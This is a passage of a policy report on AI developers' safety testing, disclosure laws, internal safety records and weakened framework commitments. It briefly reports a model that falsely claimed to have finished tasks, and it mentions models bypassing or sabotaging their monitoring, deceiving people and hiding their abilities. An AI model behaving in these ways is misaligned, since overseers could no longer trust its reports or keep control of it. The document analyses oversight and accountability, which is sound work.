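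Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report. They warned that developers may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information. If lawsuits account for 30 of the 80 that a developer loses when outsiders learn its model is dangerous, protecting developers that test and report would raise the average return on testing from 50 to 65. But victims may then go without compensation, and the developer has less reason to prevent the harm.

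### What AI developers have done

Developers' safety frameworks can contain loose commitments to testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the Emirati company G42 a score of 50% for how often it promises to test. G42 promised to report internally on its most advanced models at least every six months, but did not tie testing to growth in computing power. G42 scored zero for explaining how its tests account for improvements made to a model after its main training.

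Some commitments to test have become weaker. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticized the change, saying the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic, which had required a full assessment after a large jump in capability, later replaced that rule with risk reports every three to six months, a change that *Silent Revision* (2026) examines. A fixed schedule can catch gradual changes that a trigger would miss, but a model could improve a great deal between two reports.

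Developers have also had less time for testing. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for OpenAI's o3, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient (Outsource Accelerator, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Automation could explain part of the difference, but people involved also described the tests as less thorough and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. SB 53 did not yet exist, so competition is a better explanation than fear of compulsory disclosure.

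Testing can also stop too early. AI companies often change a model's instructions, safety filters or other parts of the system after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that six publish safety comparisons between versions. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model it sells is the one it tested. A company could therefore test a model at release, weaken a filter a month later and have no new result to disclose. The paper proposes requiring disclosure or another evaluation when a model's abilities grow, its behaviour drifts or the company changes an important component. Outside testers cannot easily do this testing themselves, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

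*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The other nine may have tested late, in private or not at all. According to the index, capability results are more common because they help to sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits.

The best evidence on motives comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which scored 186 reports that developers published with their models. The scores covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not catastrophic risk. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for environmental reporting fell from about 2 in mid-2022 to about 0.2 in 2025. An interviewee at one company said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies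 avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Environmental reporting had once been fairly detailed, so the decline was probably a choice rather than a technical problem.

Another of Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with developers suggests that a mandate could increase testing. The interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." If that is typical, a law that requires particular tests would probably lead developers to run some that nobody runs now. A law that only requires developers to disclose existing results would do much less to increase testing, and could discourage tests whose results would not help sell the model.

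Developers still need many tests for their own purposes. They cannot improve a model without measuring it, and business customers want evidence that it works. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some alarming results also have commercial value. OpenAI's August warning about Astra's hacking ability, for example, may have interested security companies.

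In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had carried out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems explained the problem to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had looked for problems and disclosed the one it found, although SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models that developers deploy. But OpenAI was already under political pressure over a series of security incidents, and customers would soon have noticed that the model falsely claimed to have finished its work, whereas they would not notice if a developer skipped a biological-weapons test.

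## What happens to internal safety debate when its records may be disclosed?

Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests, but to learn how its staff debated whether to release a model, they depend on what the staff remember or wrote down. Disclosing the written records would show which risks the company took seriously and who objected. It might also make staff less willing to object, or to do so in writing.

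AI laws provide little evidence on how possible disclosure affects internal safety debate, because even the EU's rules do not require developers to hand over minutes of internal meetings. The best evidence comes from central banking.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later those of all future meetings, after a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had warned that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

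The members neither chose nor expected this change, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. Theory predicts two opposite effects. People whose remarks will become public have a reason to prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect, but also a reason to agree with their colleagues, which is the conformity effect.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) presents a model that shows why agreement is attractive to experts. Three experts each form a view on a yes-or-no question. Competent experts always get the right answer, the others are right half the time, and outsiders never learn what the right answer was. If half of all experts are competent, outsiders who hear all three agree should raise their estimate that any one of them is competent from 50% to 64%. If one disagrees with the other two, the estimate for the dissenter should fall to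 17%, even though a lone dissenter in this example is right a quarter of the time. A company deciding whether an AI model is dangerous would want to hear an objection with those odds, but raising it would hurt the objector's reputation.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) looked for both effects in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. It compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also reflect changes in the economy and the Fed's new practice of lightly editing the transcripts. If concern for reputation drives the response to publicity, newer members should change more, because they still have reputations to build, while outsiders have already formed opinions of veterans.

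For each measure of behaviour, they used difference-in-differences to estimate how the effect of a year's experience changed after October 1993 among the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery. They also analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented prepared views of the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

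Some of the measures are counts of statements, questions and numbers. For the others, an algorithm sorted the words into 40 topics, such as inflation or financial markets, and estimated how much of each member's speech concerned each topic. The researchers could then measure how closely a member's topics matched everyone else's. They also used an earlier hand-coded record of disagreements to estimate how likely a member was to be agreeing with Greenspan, based on the topics that member raised.

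The table shows how much newer members changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% | +5.5% on one of three measures |
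| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

The results in the first column look like discipline, since newer members brought more data and raised subjects that others had not. The results in the second mostly look like conformity. Newer members still quoted more figures, but they joined in less and stayed closer to the group. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these effects, so the pattern was probably not an existing trend.

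To compare the two effects, Hansen and his co-authors measured influence, meaning how well the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan's remarks at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that discipline was probably the stronger effect. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything from it. The researchers also say that their result does not show that monetary policy improved.

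### Whether members stopped disagreeing or went elsewhere

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had studied the same change and found that members became less willing to challenge the chairman. Votes alone would have been a poor way to detect this, because some members evidently argued against a proposal and then voted for it. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and found that voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes.

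Swank and his co-authors used Meade's data to compare 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after it. Spoken dissents by voting members fell from 48 to 27, with a drop from 17 to 5 among the governors and from 31 to 22 among the regional presidents. The governors worked in the same building and could easily talk beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described a board meeting held without the presidents the day before the full meeting. He said the discussion there was much more of a real exchange than the prepared speeches that followed.

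Greenspan had predicted that publication would push debate into private conversations. Meyer's account fits that prediction, but it cannot show that publishing the transcripts caused the shift, since he joined after the change. Several governors were also replaced in these years, and the newcomers may have agreed with Greenspan more often. When Hansen and his co-authors removed all the governors except Greenspan from their analysis, their main results became stronger, so private talks among governors cannot fully explain those results.

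Decisions can improve even when open disagreement falls. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses a statistical model of the Federal Open Market Committee from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. It finds that publishing the transcripts reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, with gains in recessions and losses in booms. This was mainly because members who wanted to appear competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates. The result depends on the model's assumptions about what the right policy was, and on treating mistakes in booms and recessions as equally bad. An AI developer may not be able to treat its mistakes as equally bad, because releasing a dangerous model can be far worse than delaying a safe one.

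AI staff also have more to fear than central bankers. Fed members risked embarrassment five years later, while an engineer who writes "I think this will get someone killed" may create evidence for a lawsuit against an employer that pays partly in shares. The committee also had a strong tradition of formal meetings, which federal openness rules encourage, whereas a private company can hold the same discussion by telephone.

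### Deleted chats and copied lawyers

A company can reduce the written evidence it leaves by having messages delete automatically. According to a 2023 court filing by the Justice Department, messages in Google's internal chat system disappeared after 24 hours if the "history" setting was off, which was the default for many chats, including all those between two people. Employees had to turn history on for each chat to keep it longer. Google left that choice to them even when it was being sued and was legally required to preserve relevant evidence.

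Three federal judges criticised this in antitrust cases, and Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* collects some of their remarks. James Donato, who heard Epic Games' case over the Android app store, found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence. He let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, but did not require it to. Epic won in December 2023.

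In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in the government's internet search case against Google that the company's deletions might warrant sanctions. He imposed none, because they would not have changed his finding that Google had broken the law. In 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in the advertising case that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence and its misuse of legal privilege might well deserve sanctions. She also imposed none, because she had already found against the company on the evidence that survived.

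Google lost all three cases despite deleting messages, but nobody can tell how much more the missing chats would have hurt its defense. The only penalty in these rulings was an inference that the jury was free to ignore, which is a weak deterrent for a company with something serious to hide.

Google's "Communicate with Care" course also warned employees that regulators and opposing lawyers might read their messages, and the company discouraged words that suggested market power. Judge Mehta said Google had trained its staff quite effectively not to create bad evidence. None of the judges punished Google for this advice, and a company may lawfully ask its employees to write carefully. An AI developer could similarly tell staff to write "unexpected behaviour" instead of "deception". SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident refers to deception, so the choice of words could affect whether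 anyone recognises that an event is reportable.

Staff can also route sensitive matters through lawyers. US law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, so that clients can describe their problems honestly. Google's training told staff to include a lawyer when writing about certain contracts, and Edelman describes an accusation that the company had a policy of mislabelling sensitive information as privileged. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion does not make it privileged, but to challenge a claim of privilege, an opponent must first find out about the message and then persuade a judge to look at it.

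Attorney-client privilege protects communications, but not the facts in them. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a model bypassed its monitoring, investigators usually cannot demand the message, but they can ask the engineer what the model did, provided they know whom to ask. New disclosure laws also give developers an honest reason to consult lawyers more often, to work out what each law requires. More discussion of dangerous results may therefore become privileged, even if nobody intends to hide them.

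Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence only if the company had a duty to keep it, and in ordinary litigation that duty begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. SB 53 does not impose a general duty on developers to record arguments about a launch. A developer can therefore often delete routine chats before anyone has been harmed without breaking any rule.

### How aviation protects candour

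Aviation regulators have dealt with the same fear by limiting what they do with the information. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* recounts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme after a 1974 airline crash exposed poor information-sharing. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards voluntarily. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

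The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the identities of people who report safety problems. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA may call the reporter for more information, then stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved, alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes periodic findings. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA (2021) lists independence as a founding principle of the scheme, because people have to trust whoever receives the report.

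The stamped strip is also valuable to the reporter. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and record it. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person reported to NASA within 10 days and meets the other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and revealed no lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation found against them in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

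According to the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file reports to obtain this protection. The protection gives them a selfish reason to record their own mistakes, the opposite of the incentive at Google. It also makes the reports a poor guide to how often mistakes happen, since reports may rise only because more pilots have heard about the protection. The scheme is best at finding hazards that nobody had noticed, such as a confusing runway sign.

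AI has too few developers to copy aviation's reporting system exactly. A report of a misread sign could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report that a model sabotaged its own monitoring during an unusual experiment might identify the company, and perhaps the author, even without names. An outside body could delay or combine reports to protect people, but other developers would then get warnings later and in less detail. Immunity also suits individuals' honest mistakes better than a company's deliberate decision to accept a risk.

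Large airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, and pilots cannot choose which conversations to record. In return, US law limits who may hear the recordings. Accident investigators may not publish the audio, though they release a transcript of the relevant parts. The FAA does not use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. In a lawsuit, a party can obtain a recording only if a judge decides that the released material is not enough for a fair trial.

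Candour and record-keeping therefore need not conflict as much as they did at the Fed, because the law can require people to create a record while restricting who may see it and how they may use it. But investigators normally turn to the recorder only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for the worst AI risks.

### Options for AI developers

Laws could treat the records of a safety decision in at least four ways, which can be combined.

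A company can publish a decision and its reasons but keep the deliberation private, as Anthropic roughly did when it restricted Mythos Preview. Staff can then argue freely, and outsiders can check whether the stated reasons fit the published test results. But the company can write its reasons after the decision and leave out the strongest objections. The Fed's voting record understated disagreement among its policymakers, which suggests that a formal outcome can hide a lot of dissent.

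A developer could also publish the vote, reporting, for example, that its safety committee approved a release by five to two and that the minority thought the biological tests were too short. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes He Has*, an interview with Hays, the economist Ellen Meade notes that the Fed's statements already report each vote, with a sentence on why anyone dissented. Publishing the vote reveals little about the discussion, but it exposes dissenters to pressure. A chief executive who wants unanimity may seek it before the vote.

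The Bank of England's interest-rate committee debates freely on one day and presents prepared positions on another. Following a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, the Bank now publishes minutes summarising both days but transcripts of only the second, after eight years. Hansen and his co-authors favour this arrangement because it should keep most of the discipline while reducing conformity. An AI company could likewise leave early discussions unrecorded and require each senior official to state a position and reasons at the final meeting. The drawback is that officials may make the real decision in the unrecorded discussions.

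Companies could be required to release the full record after a delay. Researchers could then check a company's account against what its staff said at the time, and knowing this might make managers more careful. Meade argues that the delay has to be long enough that speakers do not worry about immediate readers. Yet five years was not long enough to prevent conformity at the Fed, and it is a very long time in AI. Under a five-year rule, the discussions before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would become public only in November 2027. Delayed release would therefore help historians and inform future rules, but it would do almost nothing to stop a dangerous launch. A shorter delay for regulators would help more, if they could keep the record confidential.

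The most direct response to missing records is to require developers to keep them. For each major decision to train, use or release a model, the law could require a short document listing the evidence, the alternatives, the people responsible and any unresolved objections. It could also require companies to preserve messages in the channels where staff discuss those decisions, rather than delete them by default. Regulators or auditors could inspect the material without publishing it.

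Managers could easily meet a record-keeping duty without documenting the real debate. They could settle the matter privately and then write a tidy record, much as Meyer's colleagues talked the day before the transcribed meeting. Preserving everything would also expose users' data and minor workplace disputes, and would give thieves a valuable target. A narrow duty that covers a few important decisions is easier to check than a duty to record every conversation. It should also specify that test results and incident logs do not become privileged just because a lawyer received them.

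One way to protect written dissent is to let employees who disagree with a safety decision add a signed note to the record, which managers could answer but not edit or remove. The company would have to show the note to the board before going ahead, and keep it for the regulator. Whistleblower laws already protect some reports of serious danger or lawbreaking, but they may not cover a researcher who just thinks a test was too short. A formal note would make such disagreement an ordinary part of the process and provide evidence later that the company had been warned.

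These notes would need limits on their use, as cockpit recordings do. Managers would discourage people from writing notes if every note could appear in a damages claim, but a complete ban on using them in court might cost victims their best evidence that a company knew the danger. A reasonable compromise would let a judge release a note when a fair trial requires it, though this would still discourage some people from writing them. Employees may also file notes mainly to protect themselves, as pilots do, and the board could start to ignore them.

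For most developers, requiring a short record of the debate, with protection for dissent, seems better than publishing the whole debate. The regulator could read the record, and the decision would be published. Staff would have to commit to positions, but not every half-formed thought would become public. The record's value depends on a regulator reading it before the model's release or soon after. Otherwise, like the cockpit recorder, it would mostly help to explain accidents.

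## How complete and accurate are AI developers' disclosures?

AI developers' disclosures have large gaps, and researchers know much more about what is missing than about whether the published information is accurate. In some cases, a developer may have broken the law by not publishing required information. In others, the developer seems to have used a loophole or vague wording to avoid giving useful information. Many disclosures are thin because the developer chose to say little and no law required more.

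Regulators can penalise a developer for breaking a disclosure rule, but they usually have to rewrite the rule to close a loophole or demand more detail. When a fact is missing, it is often hard to tell whether the developer broke a rule, used a loophole or wasn't required to give that much detail, because developers and their critics disagree about what the rules mean.

### The transparency index

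The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have produced since 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about how it built its leading model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use the model and how the company handles misuse. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, seven companies submitted their own answers and the researchers gathered public information on six others. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or disclose more, which raised scores by about 10 points on average.

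The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. IBM earned all 34 points for explaining how it built its model, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3. But IBM may have had less to protect, since it put the cost of its Granite 3 model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs.

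The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and test results before it buys. Their high scores fit the theory that firms disclose what their customers reward.

Even the test results that companies publish are hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the models' training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

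The 17-point fall probably overstates the decline. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a broad description of its model's abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The group of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the four newcomers at 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large.

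Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025 than in 2024 and two scored higher. The largest drops were Mistral's (37 points), Meta's (29) and OpenAI's (14). Mistral submitted its own answers in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves and may have missed some. Among all the companies contacted, the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

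Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact are better evidence of decline than the average, because they do not depend on how the researchers word their questions. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

The index provides little evidence about accuracy, since companies earn points for disclosing a fact and the researchers mostly cannot verify it. It also provides little evidence about the effects of the new laws, because the 2025 edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which came out before SB 53 applied and before the EU could impose fines. That edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. Its scores are best read as a baseline of what companies published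 when disclosure was mostly voluntary.

### Training-data summaries in the EU

Evidence of possible breaches is stronger in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, this requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

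At first the leading developers largely ignored the duty to publish a summary of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published short passages about training data with their new models, with far less detail than the template requires. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still found no proper summary from any leading developer. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five summaries for other models and passed four, including those from the open-source company Hugging Face and a Swiss public consortium. The fifth, Microsoft's summary for a small model called Phi, failed.

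If small teams could fill in the template, OpenAI and Google could have too. Blankvoort and his co-authors suggest that large developers were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the European Commission could not enforce it. If so, their failure to fill in the template was a kind of evasion as well as a breach.

Developers began publishing summaries as the enforcement date approached. In mid-2026, Maynard, who maintains a dataset of the summaries, counted seven developers that had filed for eleven models. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By August 7, five days after enforcement began, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

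Later that month the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks about compliance. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had grown to 80 summaries, and 46 models still apparently lacked one.

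The legal duty was the same in March as in August, so the threat of penalties probably explains much of the increase. Press coverage may have helped, and the researchers also became better at finding summaries that already existed.

The 46 missing summaries may not all be breaches. The list is preliminary, and some summaries are hard to find. OpenAI had put one on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's own documents. A developer also may not need a separate summary for a model it built from another. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna.

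Penalties appear to have increased the number of disclosures more than their quality. In August, the average grade was about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites its software collected data from, although the template includes a question about them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but not which edition, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day, so readers could not tell how much was newer.

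In December, GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a C and a D+. The Swiss consortium's first model had an A and an A+. The graders designed their own scoring method and want more disclosure, so another group might have been more lenient about the vague passages, but leaving out website names that the template asks for is clearly an omission.

The risk of copyright lawsuits gives developers a strong motive to be this vague. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one case over its training data, and a detailed summary could help other authors sue. Developers that use only public-domain or openly licensed material risk much less by naming their sources, which may partly explain why small open projects score so well.

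### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation of a breach in the United States concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI treated it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity ability, a level that triggers extra safeguards under its safety framework. This was a precaution, as OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

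The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of the required safeguards. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). If the accusation was correct, OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which makes developers' safety frameworks binding.

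OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers.

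Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the field in completing long tasks by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

Outsiders can settle the first disagreement, about what the framework meant, by reading it, but they cannot determine what the model was able to do, because OpenAI chose the indirect tests and its own staff interpreted the results. To determine that, the state would need access to those tests and to people who understand them.

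In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the accusation remained unproven when Nolan reported it. The accusation still shows one way disclosure can work. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model, which anyone could compare.

OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the launch, since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically asks companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

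### Changes that developers do not point out

*Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how often developers revise their safety frameworks and how clearly they disclose the changes. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve from twelve developers. Seven had published at least two versions, and he traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions.

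A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, how binding it was, who had to act, what they had to disclose, or what followed from a test result. Changing "we will" to "we may" counted, but renumbering a paragraph did not. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

He used two standards. Under the strict one, a change is silent unless a reader could learn from the account that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient one, a change is silent only if the account lacks even a general mention of it. A developer that drops a test and writes "we updated our evaluation rules" passes the lenient standard but fails the strict one.

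Developers published some account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
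|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
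| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework in 75% of cases. If the 173 commitments they added are also counted as changes, the share falls to about 48%. Zhu's rules count a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding the 54 commitments of this kind lowers the 75% to 70%.

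Some of the losses are substantial. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models, leaving only a clause that makes outside evaluation discretionary. Its list of twelve changes omitted this. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds was a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The company later removed the dates and the example, and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

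Weakenings were also more likely than strengthenings to be silent under the strict standard, by 70% to 52%. Under the lenient standard the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore seem to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but describe weakenings more vaguely.

That pattern could come from deliberate concealment, but Zhu does not claim that it does. The staff who write these accounts may simply be proud of the new safeguards they worked on. They may also think of a revision by theme and not notice how many individual promises changed under each heading.

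The study's main weakness is that AI models did most of the coding. Anthropic's Claude made the first decisions under Zhu's instructions. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. Two different Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They mostly agreed with Zhu on what had changed, but their agreement on how clearly developers had announced the changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

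Most of those disagreements were about whether an account identified a change fully or only in part. In the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's, so it looks fairly reliable. The lenient rate is less reliable, since it fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. Every AI coder was a version of Claude, so they may share the same mistakes, including about Anthropic's own framework.

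Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. SB 53 requires only a justification, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a description of how and why a framework has changed. A developer can satisfy either with a general statement. Even a long explanation can be incomplete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework but failed to fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

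A developer could easily produce a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of the marked-up revisions and found five material changes. The markings showed all five, while Anthropic's written explanations alone would have left two unclear. However, a marked-up copy does not separate important edits from minor ones, so a developer could hide an important deletion among hundreds of small corrections. A list of material changes would help, although the developer would still decide what counted as material.

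Regulators could also make the comparison themselves. Signatories to the EU's Code already have to send the AI Office each update within five business days, so the Office has the documents it needs.

### Promises to pause

The most important promises in these frameworks were to stop training or releasing models if they became too dangerous to handle. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 measures, using evidence up to June 3, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

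The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the grading penalised companies that let customers run and adapt models themselves. The grades are therefore open to dispute, but anyone can check the finding about pauses against the frameworks.

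Anthropic's case is the clearest. Its first framework committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to follow its safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. Under the revised framework, Anthropic would still pause training if a model reached a certain level before the required security was in place.

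Version 3.0, published in the first half of 2026, removed that commitment as well. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, and only while it keeps a significant lead. This time it announced the change openly, saying that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and that the industry as a whole would have to deal with the other risks.

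This reasoning has some merit. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, a less careful company may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. A promise that a company will not keep is also worse than no promise, because it misleads people who rely on it.

Under the new condition, a developer has to stop only if it has a significant lead. If two developers are level, neither has to stop, even though the promise is most needed then because they are under the most pressure to cut corners. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments.

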